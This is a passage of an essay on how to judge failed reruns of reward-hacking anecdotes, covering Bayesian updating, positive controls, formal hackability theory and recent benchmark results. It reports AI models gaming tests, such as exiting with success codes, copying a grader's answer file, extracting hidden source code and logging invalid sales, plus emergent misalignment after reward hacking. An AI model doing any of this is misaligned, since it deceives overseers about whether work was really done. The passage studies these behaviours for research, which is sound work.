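Outsiders can't repeat an experiment exactly if a company keeps the model and training code private. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks also became misaligned in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

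The researchers who ran the rerun couldn't use Anthropic's model, Claude, and didn't know the details of its training. They instead used four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from GPT-OSS, and gave them programming problems with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program exit with a success code before the tests had checked its answer. As in Anthropic's experiment, some models learned about the loopholes from instructions that also forbade using them. Others learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents during earlier training.

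| Anthropic's finding | Result with open models |
|---|---|
| Models learn to hack when their instructions describe the hacks | Reproduced in all four models, with most settings |
| Models learn to hack after training on documents about the hacks | Reproduced in both Olmo models but neither GPT-OSS model |
| Hacking leads to misalignment elsewhere | Partly reproduced, with large differences between models and tests |
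| Training on the documents does not cause misalignment by itself | Not reproduced, since misalignment rose in two of the four models |

The rerun reproduced the reward hacking much more successfully than its supposed consequences. One small Olmo model behaved badly in 65 per cent of trials on one misalignment test but in only 2.5 to 5.5 per cent on three others. In a second run, the same model behaved badly in 39 per cent of trials on the first test.

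The weaker result for misalignment is hard to interpret because Golechha and colleagues also changed how they measured it. Anthropic's judges sometimes counted confused or garbled answers from the open models as misaligned, so the rerun used a stricter judge. It also dropped two of the six tests, one of which required decoding a cipher that most of the models couldn't read. These changes make sense for small models, but because of them the new rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

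As a check, Golechha and colleagues trained the larger Olmo model on insecure code, which other researchers had shown could cause emergent misalignment. This raised the model's misalignment score by only about 4 per cent. If an established method has such a small effect in this set-up, a small effect from reward hacking isn't much evidence against Anthropic's result.

To get the successful part of the reproduction, the researchers also switched to harder programming problems, and they had to encourage the models trained on documents to explore more before they would learn to hack. These changes are fine for showing that open models can learn these hacks, but they would bias an estimate of how often they do, because the researchers kept adjusting the set-up until hacking appeared.

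### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because predicting the result also requires auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

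A rerun might test the hypothesis that the original search found an exploit. Expecting the exploit to reappear might also require assuming that the environment still has the loophole, the new optimizer behaves like the old one, the search lasts long enough, and the researchers would recognize the exploit if they saw it. If the hypothesis and these assumptions together imply that the exploit will appear, its absence means that at least one of them is false. Usually they imply only that it will probably appear, so its absence could also be bad luck.

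Duhem still thought some explanations were better than others, and that scientists had to use good sense to decide which assumption to give up. Good sense helps less, though, when people already disagree about the story.

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem, which he called the experimenter's regress, in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was a dispute over gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To know whether those detectors were good enough, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, which was what they had built the detectors to find out.

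A believer in the exploit can call every failed rerun incompetent, on the grounds that a competent one would have found it. A sceptic can dismiss every successful rerun by saying the researchers adjusted the set-up until they got the result they wanted. If both judge a rerun's quality only by its result, more reruns won't help them agree.

A positive control is the best way to resolve a dispute over whether the rerun was faithful, because it tests whether the same setup can reproduce another known result. Believers in the original story and sceptics have to choose the control beforehand, along with how closely the new result must match the old one. Otherwise each side can pick a control that supports its view of the rerun.

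Collins doubted that such checks could fully settle a dispute. In the gravitational-wave case, physicists tested detectors with artificial pulses, but Weber could reply that real waves might look different. This is a good objection to some controls. For example, completing the first level of Q\*bert is a poor control for the glitch, because a player can do it perfectly and still miss the glitch by leaving out a short pause. The objection is much weaker if the control depends on the same parts of the program as the exploit.

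Lenat's paper contains a suitable control for H59. Eurisko once generalized a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version was useless, so Eurisko deleted it and created heuristics to prevent similar mistakes. If the recovered program can repeat this, its code for creating and rating heuristics probably works. But Lenat doesn't report how often this happened, so anyone rerunning Eurisko should also look for something more common, such as the elementary set theory results it shared with AM.

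### Reviving the Logic Theorist

*Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) gives an example of a strict control. Shrager revived the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in logic. Some people consider it the first AI program. Shrager used a version that another programmer had published in 1963, copying the code from the old report and writing a new interpreter to run its obsolete language, IPL-V.

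Once the program stopped crashing, its mistakes became much harder to spot. The Logic Theorist searches for proofs, so it is supposed to try steps that don't work and then backtrack. When it failed to prove an easy theorem, Shrager often couldn't tell whether that was a bug or part of a normal search. One of the original programmers had described the same difficulty decades earlier.

The worst bug was in a function that copies lists. Shrager's version seemed to match the manual, both to him and to Claude, the language model he used to help him debug. They then compared it with a working version of the function on punched cards from 1962. The two differed, and changing one line fixed the bug, which they could not have resolved from the manual alone.

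Shrager's revived program proved 16 of 23 theorems, a result he called consistent with the original's known behaviour. This is a fairly loose check, since 14 or 18 might have seemed consistent too. His run also used a much lower limit on effort than the one in the 1963 report.

*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026), a later paper on the same project, used a stricter test. David Moews wrote another interpreter, gave the program the input printed in the 1963 report and compared the results with the printed output. They were almost identical, differing only in the effort counts and some memory addresses, and he could explain both differences. A seriously faulty interpreter would be unlikely to produce such a close match by accident.

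They then tried to reproduce the program's most famous result, proofs of 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. The code for the version that did this wasn't available to them, so they ran the versions from 1956 and 1963. The 1956 version proved 40 theorems, and the 1963 version proved 33, plus two with doubtful proofs. Comparing individual theorems is a better check than comparing totals, because the 1956 version failed to prove at least one theorem that the original had proved, despite its higher total. An exact match may not be possible, since the original team doesn't seem to have published its time and memory limits.

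Moews had to repair both programs before they would run properly. The 1956 listing used operations it never defined, and one routine could loop forever. Repairs like these are risky when someone is looking for an exploit, because the bug they fix may be the loophole. The 1963 version, for instance, produced a proof of a theorem that Newell, Shaw and Simon had said their program couldn't prove, because its rule for chaining steps together was wrong. If Moews had corrected that rule too, the proof would probably have disappeared, and he might have concluded that the old program had never found it.

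## How much should a failed rerun lower confidence in that one story?

A failed rerun should lower confidence in a story more when the rerun was likely to succeed if the story was true. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the drop from someone's confidence before the rerun and the chances of a failure if the story is true and if it is false. If a failure is about as likely either way, confidence should barely change. If a rerun of a true story would almost never fail, confidence should drop a lot.

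*Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015) applies the rule to someone who admires a researcher whose result others can't reproduce. The admirer starts with odds of 50 to 1 that the result is true. If a failure is half as likely when the result is true as when it is false, one failure halves the odds to 25 to 1. In the paper's example, ten failures of varying quality bring the odds down to 0.54 to 1, or a probability of about 35 per cent. So the admirer can reasonably keep believing the result after one failure, but not after ten like these.

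### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher writes that a simulated crane, which was supposed to stack containers, learned to earn points by repeatedly lifting and dropping the same one. We count the story as true if a search found this exploit at least once. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Before any rerun, the story is 85 per cent likely to be true. Someone then reconstructs the experiment from the published description and tries five seeds. If the story is true, there is a 70 per cent chance that the loophole still exists in the new environment and a 70 per cent chance that the rerun is faithful enough to find it. Each seed then has a one in three chance of finding the exploit, so at least one of the five finds it with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. A rerun of a true story succeeds only if all three conditions hold, so its chance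 of success is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.87, or about 43 per cent. If the story is false, the rerun always fails.

Now imagine 10,000 stories like this one, each with one such rerun. About 3,617 of the reruns succeed and 6,383 fail, for these reasons:

| Reason for the failure | Number of reruns | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | 2,550 | 40% |
| Unfaithful rerun | 1,785 | 28% |
| False story | 1,500 | 23% |
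| Bad luck with the seeds | 548 | 9% |

After a failure, the story is therefore still about 77 per cent likely to be true, down from 85. The drop is small because a failure was the more likely outcome, at 64 per cent. A success would have been much more informative, because under these assumptions it would have proved the story true.

The share of failures assigned to each cause depends partly on how we count cases with two causes. In 765 of the 2,550 cases with a changed environment, the rerun was also unfaithful, so it would have failed anyway. If we counted those cases as unfaithful reruns, the 40 and 28 per cent would swap places, but the 23 per cent for a false story would stay the same.

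### The same story with a better rerun

Suppose someone recovers the original code and environment instead of reconstructing the experiment, and runs 20 seeds. If the story is true, the loophole is certainly still there, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the recovered program behaves like the original. If it does, and each seed has a one in three chance of finding the exploit, at least one of the 20 almost certainly will. If this rerun fails, confidence in the story falls from 85 per cent to about 22 per cent.

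However, the first reported discovery rate is usually too high. If the true rate is 5 per cent, a rerun with 20 seeds has a 64 per cent chance of finding the exploit, and the same failure lowers confidence only to about 69 per cent.

| Rerun | Chance of success if the story is true | How many times likelier a failure is if the story is false | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, 5 seeds, rate of one in three | 43% | 1.7 | 77% |
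| Original code, 20 seeds, rate of one in three | 95% | 20 | 22% |
| Original code, 20 seeds, rate of 5% | 61% | 2.6 | 69% |

The more likely the rerun was to succeed if the story were true, the more its failure should lower confidence in the story. The number of seeds and the hours of work matter only because they affect that chance.

The third column is a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It doesn't depend on how confident anyone was beforehand, so people who disagree about the story can still agree on the Bayes factor. A researcher can also use it to work out how much more to believe in an effect. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) argues that some other methods, including Simonsohn's small-telescopes test, can't be used for this.

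A Bayes factor depends on what the story's defenders are assumed to believe. Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed a version for replications in 2014, which *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) describes as comparing a hypothesis of no effect with the position of an advocate who expects an effect like the original one. If an advocate of the crane story expects the exploit in one run out of three, 20 seeds without it are strong evidence against that position. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the exploit happened once and might be rare.

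A more accurate simulator may remove the error that an optimizer exploited, which makes a failed rerun less informative about the original. More accurate equipment can help in other replications. For example, Earp and Trafimow reasonably argue that using laser beams instead of students with stopwatches made a replication of a walking-speed study more valid.

### Failures that share a cause

Earp and Trafimow multiply the odds by a new ratio for each failure. This works if the reruns fail independently, but reruns often share an environment or a library.

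Suppose three people each do the five-seed reconstruction of the crane experiment, and all three fail. If each chose a different environment and wrote new code, so that each had a separate chance of success, confidence falls to about 52 per cent. If all three used the same environment and code, they have done one reconstruction with 15 seeds, and confidence falls only to 74 per cent. A million more seeds wouldn't lower it further, because there is still a 51 per cent chance that this reconstruction could never have found the exploit.

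The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how damaging a shared fault can be. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they calculated where the wreck was likely to be after four unsuccessful searches. They multiplied the initial probability of each possible location by the chance that the searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This is the same calculation as in the crane example.

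In one of those efforts, two ships listened for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues estimated that the ships had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one. If the crash destroyed either both beacons or neither, the chance was only 72 per cent. Stone and colleagues gave the second possibility three times as much weight as the first, for an overall estimate of 77 per cent.

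The wreck turned out to be in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, connected it to a fully charged battery and got no signal, so both beacons had probably failed in the crash. Stone and colleagues' figures imply a 16 per cent chance that both would fail and a 23 per cent chance of hearing nothing from a wreck within range. So if the wreck was within range and the ships heard nothing, there was about a 70 per cent chance that both beacons were dead, and listening again would have achieved very little.

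They doubted the beacons at the time and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area on that map. They later wrote that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together. Dividing the blame for a failed rerun uses the same kind of joint calculation.

The sonar searches had something like a positive control. They picked up small objects on the ocean floor, including oil drums, which was good evidence that the equipment could have detected a wreck. Stone and colleagues could therefore be fairly confident in ruling out the areas the sonar had covered.

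### Which check to do first

After a failed rerun, checking the possible causes in a sensible order can save a lot of work. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) studies the same problem for broken devices such as printers. If exactly one part is faulty, and checking a part reveals whether it works, the plan that takes the least effort on average is to divide each part's probability of being faulty by the effort needed to check it, then check the parts from the highest result to the lowest.

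Here is how that would work for the failed reconstruction of the crane experiment, with invented costs:

| Check | Explanation it tests | Share of blame | Hours | Percentage points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the story to its first record | False story | 23% | 4 | 5.8 |
| Trigger the exploit by hand in the old and new versions | Changed environment | 40% | 8 | 5.0 |
| Run a positive control | Unfaithful rerun | 28% | 20 | 1.4 |
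| Run more seeds | Bad luck | 9% | 40 | 0.2 |

Following this order and stopping at the first problem takes about 21 hours on average, compared with about 64 for the reverse order. But many people would start by running more seeds, because that only requires leaving the computer on.

Assuming that only one thing went wrong is less safe for reruns than for printers. In the crane example, 12 per cent of failures involve both a closed loophole and an unfaithful rerun. It is therefore worth fixing the first problem found and running the search again before deciding that this problem explains the whole failure.

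A check may also test several explanations at once. In Breese and Heckerman's example, someone who can't print over a network tries printing locally, which can rule out a whole group of possible faults. Triggering the crane exploit by hand is useful in the same way. Suppose that one in five false stories describes a real loophole that no search found. If the exploit works by hand in the new environment, the environment didn't cause the failed rerun, and the story is also less likely to be false. Confidence rises to about 89 per cent, higher than before the failed rerun. If a reliable trigger doesn't work there, confidence falls to 68 per cent. Triggering the exploit is therefore a good first check if it takes only an hour or two.

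If the original code, environment and seed survive, the first test should be a rerun with that seed. Success would prove the story true, and failure would rule out a changed environment and, in most cases, bad luck as explanations.

### What if the inputs are guesses?

Nobody knows whether a reconstruction has a 70 or a 50 per cent chance of being faithful, so the calculation could make a guess look more precise than it is. The best response is to repeat the calculation with different guesses and see which conclusions still hold.

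Suppose that, for the five-seed reconstruction, the chance that the loophole was open and the chance that the rerun was faithful could each be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. Confidence in the story after a failure would then be between 63 and 82 per cent, so the story would still be more likely true than not. To lower confidence from 85 per cent to below 50 per cent, a failed rerun must have had at least an 82 per cent chance of succeeding if the story was true, and few reconstructions from a short description are that reliable.

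The starting confidence matters more. A story that starts at 60 per cent, perhaps because it comes from an unnamed source, falls to 46 per cent after the same failed reconstruction. A story that starts at 99 per cent, because there are logs and a video whose origin is clear, is still 83 per cent likely to be true after the original code fails to reproduce the behaviour on 20 seeds.

The 22 per cent figure is much more sensitive to its assumptions than the 77 per cent one. If the recovered program's chance of behaving like the original is 99 per cent instead of 95, confidence falls to about 6 per cent; if it is 80 per cent, confidence falls only to 53 per cent. By contrast, raising the reconstruction's chance of being faithful from 70 to 74 per cent changes the result by less than one percentage point. When a rerun seems almost certain to succeed, the updated confidence depends heavily on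 the small chance that it would fail anyway, which is hard to estimate. Stone and colleagues faced this problem when aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. They thought this was so unlikely under their assumptions that they allowed a 70 per cent chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons.

An unknown discovery rate causes a similar problem. If rates of one in three and 5 per cent seem equally likely, the failed repeat with 20 seeds leaves confidence at about 56 per cent. We get this figure by averaging the chances of failure under the two rates and then applying Bayes' rule, so it differs from the average of 22 and 69 per cent. If the story is true, the failure also makes the lower rate almost eight times as likely as the higher one.

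If we assume that reruns of false stories always fail, a failure may look more damaging than it is. Some false stories, such as Hamilton's drone story, describe behaviour that a new search could easily produce. If reruns of false crane stories succeeded 30 per cent of the time, the failed reconstruction would lower confidence to 82 per cent instead of 77, and a success would no longer prove the story true.

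### Can a defender always find another excuse?

Defenders of the crane story could blame the failed rerun on the compiler, then on the random number generator if the compiler turns out to be fine, and then on something else. Earp and Trafimow quote the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wrote that people with enough imagination can save any theory from refutation by adjusting the assumptions around it. If so, calculating how much the rerun should lower confidence might seem pointless.

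But the calculation already accounts for these excuses by allowing a 5 per cent chance that the recovered program differed from the original in some way that mattered, such as being built with a different compiler. That allowance is almost the only reason confidence falls to 22 per cent rather than close to zero. Raising confidence again after naming the compiler as a possible difference would count the same 5 per cent twice.

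Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes an ad hoc excuse as an assumption that was unlikely beforehand but would explain the unwelcome result very well. Anyone who defends the story with such an excuse has to account for how unlikely the excuse was. Gershman also argues that it can be rational to blame an assumption instead of a well-supported theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. Astronomers found Neptune a year later.

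Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without it. So a new prediction doesn't make an excuse true, and a few confirmations from eager observers may not either. But both excuses predicted something astronomers would not otherwise have expected to see, so they could find out that one was right and the other wrong.

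Psychologists have tested whether replications fail because they are unfaithful to the original study. *Many Labs 5*, by Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, reran ten replications whose designs had worried the original researchers before anyone collected data. Only one of the ten had found a statistically significant effect. Several laboratories ran each study with both the old procedures and revised ones that experts had reviewed in advance. If the old procedures were to blame, the revised ones should have produced clearly larger effects. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised procedures and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

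These results show that people can turn a complaint about fidelity into a prediction and test it. They don't show that such complaints are usually excuses, since they come from only ten selected psychology studies. A missing line of code can also stop a program from working in a way that a slightly different questionnaire wouldn't disrupt a study.

Before a rerun, the story's defenders and critics should write down how likely the rerun is to succeed if the story is true, and which differences from the original might matter. Defenders who give it a 95 per cent chance can't reasonably dismiss a failure later. If they give it only a 30 per cent chance, a failure should lower confidence in the story only slightly, but everyone will know beforehand that the rerun is a weak test.

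Anyone who offers a new excuse after the failure should say what it predicts. Suppose the compiler accounts for half of the 5 per cent chance that the recovered program was different. If that excuse is right, the exploit will reappear with the old compiler. If it does reappear, the story is true, and if it doesn't, confidence should fall from 22 to about 13 per cent. An excuse that predicts nothing should leave confidence at 22 per cent.

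The hobbyists attributed the failed attempts at the Q\*bert glitch to a missing pause. That explanation led to a new prediction that anyone with a console and the cartridge could test.

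## What evidence for reward hacking does not depend on the old stories?

Even if every anecdote in the collections were false, there would still be good reasons to expect reward hacking. Researchers have proved that almost any score differs somewhere from what its designers want, and in 2025 and 2026 they counted how often language models exploit such differences. The counts range from none to more than three-quarters of runs, so it matters what each one measured.

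### Why almost every score has a loophole

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which is what the optimizer gets. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, for which:

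- J_true(π) < J_true(π′)
- J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

The proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. For example, the warehouse scanner scores shuttling above loading the truck.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. To raise its score on that proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, so the owner's total can't fall even if the kitchen is left dirty.

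That second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, with average rewards of 0.5 and 0, but the true averages are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this. It covers any set of policies that contains some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies identically. So a proxy is safe in this sense only if it is useless or agrees with the designers about every comparison. (The paper's abstract mentions only the useless kind.)

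The proof is short for policies that can remember what has happened so far. Suppose one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. An agent that picks one of these two at random at the start can get any average reward in between, depending on the odds. For any other policy, some odds give the agent the same average true reward as that policy, and some odds give it the same average proxy reward. If these odds differ, an agent using odds halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

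The theorem still applies when we consider only policies with nearly the best possible score. If the list of policies is finite, there is always some imperfect but useful proxy that is unhackable, except in a rare case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. But the designers may not have chosen such a proxy.

Many of the old stories, such as Sims's twitching swimmers, involve wrong physics rather than a badly chosen score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to these cases by keeping the reward fixed and comparing two sets of rules for what happens after each action, such as a simulator's and the real world's. When the set of policies is large, some pair will almost always rank in opposite orders under the two sets of rules. For finite sets, the theory doesn't guarantee that an imperfect but safe simulator exists.

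### Why a loophole can go unused

Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely a search is to try either policy. Both policies may also score lower on the proxy than the intended behaviour does, in which case optimizing the proxy would not favour either of them.

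The definition even covers excellent behaviour that earns a low score. A robot rewarded for washing dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, and the proxy would rank this too low. Nobody expects a search for better dishwashing to find that behaviour. The theorem therefore makes it easy to believe that a loophole existed in any particular story, but it doesn't show how often a search finds one.

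In what Skalse and colleagues call the first peer-reviewed study devoted to reward hacking, Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote deliberately faulty proxy rewards for several environments and trained agents on them. The agents hacked the reward in five of nine settings. Because every proxy was faulty, this is an early count of how often a loophole leads to hacking, though nine settings is a small sample.

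Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers had already used. Better optimization produced a cartwheeling robot that outperformed earlier ones so much that it broke the simulator. Repeating the experiment with an older algorithm would probably have produced only running.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one training environment, the hacking rate was 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45 to 50 per cent for three models with 7 or 8 billion. A team that tested only the small model might have concluded that the environment was fairly safe.

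### Eight tests of finished models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to test language models that companies had already trained. Three of the settings involved coding or a command line.

In the sales setting, a model records the day's confirmed sales and is $45,000 short of its quarterly quota. Its emails contain only one valid sale, worth about $30,000, so it can reach the quota only by logging an invalid one, such as a sale that belongs to a colleague. In the customer service setting, the model is supposed to give every customer a link to rate its performance. The hacking rate there is how much more often it withholds the link from rude customers than from friendly ones. In each of two coding settings, one test expects a wrong answer, so a program that passes every test can't be correct.

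All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Most of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The more lasting result comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model hacked more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These increases are relative, so a 170 per cent rise would turn a rate of 10 per cent into 27 per cent. Averaged across models, the increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

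Some of this increase probably reflects greater ability. Before the extra training, the models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and falsifying paperwork requires being able to complete it. In several of the settings, a model also can't fully succeed by honest means. Its behavior there may differ from its behavior when honest and dishonest methods would both work.

### When an honest route is available

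In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) left both routes open in two of their three tasks. They gave language models data with 50 numerical features per sample and asked them to write a program that makes predictions. Each model could edit its program, check its score on a public test and try again until time ran out. This makes the model a kind of optimizer, unlike a model that answers a single question.

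In the first task, every sample belongs to an entity, such as a particular user, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. A program can look up an entity's earlier results instead of learning a general pattern. This raises the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test with new entities. In the second task, the public test contains near-copies of training samples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no program can have a real success rate above 50 per cent.

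Prasad and colleagues tested seven models on 180 tasks each. In half of the instructions, they asked only for a high score, and in the other half they also prohibited shortcuts like these. Two language models judged the results.

| Model | Hacking rate without the rule | Hacking rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
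| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The column without the rule is weaker evidence of hacking, because a model told only to raise the public score might reasonably use a customer's past results to predict that customer's next one, which is ordinary statistics. The 54 per cent in the column with the rule is better evidence because the rule explicitly forbids this shortcut.

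Kimi K2.5's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8 per cent.

The overall rate also combines very different rates for individual tasks: 82.5 per cent with shared entities, 72.5 per cent with near-copies and 16.3 per cent with coin flips. A report on the same models, working in the same way, could therefore describe widespread cheating or mostly honest work, depending on the task.

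Prasad and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result of their own. In a preliminary experiment on other data, telling the models to log their work had eliminated cheating in a small sample. In BAITBENCH they tried a stronger version that also required the models to judge whether each logged experiment was valid. The hacking rate was 56.3 per cent with this step and 55.6 per cent without it. A small experiment can be as misleading about the absence of hacking as about its presence.

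Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found much lower rates when testing 13 models on office-like computing tasks that they could complete honestly. The share of tasks in which a model used an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, used exploits in 0.6 per cent.

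Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, for a total of 180. The two DeepSeek figures match 1 and 25 exploits out of 180, so the rates were probably calculated from that total. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of zero exploits is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent.

This more than twentyfold difference seems to strongly support Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' finding about reinforcement learning. But when they compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, another model that DeepSeek made from V3, the rate rose by only 56 per cent, so the direction of the effect seems much more reliable than its size.

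Thaman also showed how easily a changed environment can hide a hack. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers, which took two steps. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, o3 did the task as intended. Across the benchmark, simple fixes like this reduced the average rate of reward hacking from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent.

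### How cheating distorts a measurement

In June, METR (2026) found reward hacking while trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules. In one, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

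METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, which gives an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

The gap could be large even if the model cheated on only a few tasks, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR says that it detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but its report doesn't give the rate. The report is good evidence that hacking happens without anyone planting a loophole, but weaker evidence of how often it happens.

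The benchmark percentages have clear denominators, but the runs they count took place in environments that researchers built to be hackable. Benchmark designers also have little reason to keep a task that no model hacks. The percentages therefore don't measure what share of all loopholes optimizers exploit.

### EleutherAI's failed attempt

Negative results help correct for this selection, but people publish fewer of them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a useful example. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to watch reward hacking emerge during training, so it created about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole in the code that checks the answers. Some loopholes were trivial, such as accepting any program that contained a particular comment. Each problem also included a hint that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

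The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models either one attempt or several with feedback, varied the mix of loopholes and adjusted the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and even that overstated the hacking because the measure included genuine attempts with bugs that the weak checks had missed.

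The models learned to hack if the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI thought this was too unlike ordinary training to be useful, so it set reinforcement learning aside for the time being. Instead, it trained models directly on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. With a prompt to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. Without one, GPT-OSS still used about 25 per cent and Qwen less than 5 per cent.

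EleutherAI suspected from this that Qwen models don't generalize a tendency to hack from one problem to another. That would explain the slow progress, since a model that learns one of 26 tricks would gain little on problems that need a different one.

A later experiment points to an additional explanation. EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on documents about exploits, including those in its own problems, and released the result as *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*. This model went from occasional to almost constant hacking within tens of steps of reinforcement learning when many of the problems had loopholes it already tended to exploit, but not when such problems were rare.

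Both outcomes came from the same starting model, so the mix of problems must have made the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the original Qwen3-8B hacked in only 0.9 per cent of attempts, even with a prompt asking it to, so there were very few hacks for training to reward. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits rarely become dominant unless the model happens to find them often enough at the start.

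Qwen models can also learn to reward hack. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that all four models it tested, including two from earlier Qwen generations, learned to hack after a prompt or earlier training documents had described the hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that some models find an exploit without help, while others find it only after seeing a few examples of cheating in earlier training.

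EleutherAI's failure is therefore evidence that a loophole and a reward for using it aren't enough to produce reward hacking. Longer training might still have worked, because the researchers could only study runs within their budget. The failure also shows that "within reach" is ambiguous, since the models could use these exploits when asked but hardly ever tried them unprompted. Anyone who explains a failure by saying the exploit was out of reach should measure how often the optimizer tries it before training begins.

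### Does this apply to evolution and game-playing agents?

Most of the old stories are about evolutionary algorithms or agents that learned a game from scratch, and the new percentages don't apply directly to them.

One reason is that language models respond to instructions as well as scores. The rule against shortcuts cut GPT-5.4's hacking rate by 24 points in BAITBENCH, and a warning about disqualification had a large effect on o3 in the RE-Bench rerun. An evolutionary algorithm can't follow instructions, so neither obedience nor a misunderstood request can explain whether it uses a loophole.

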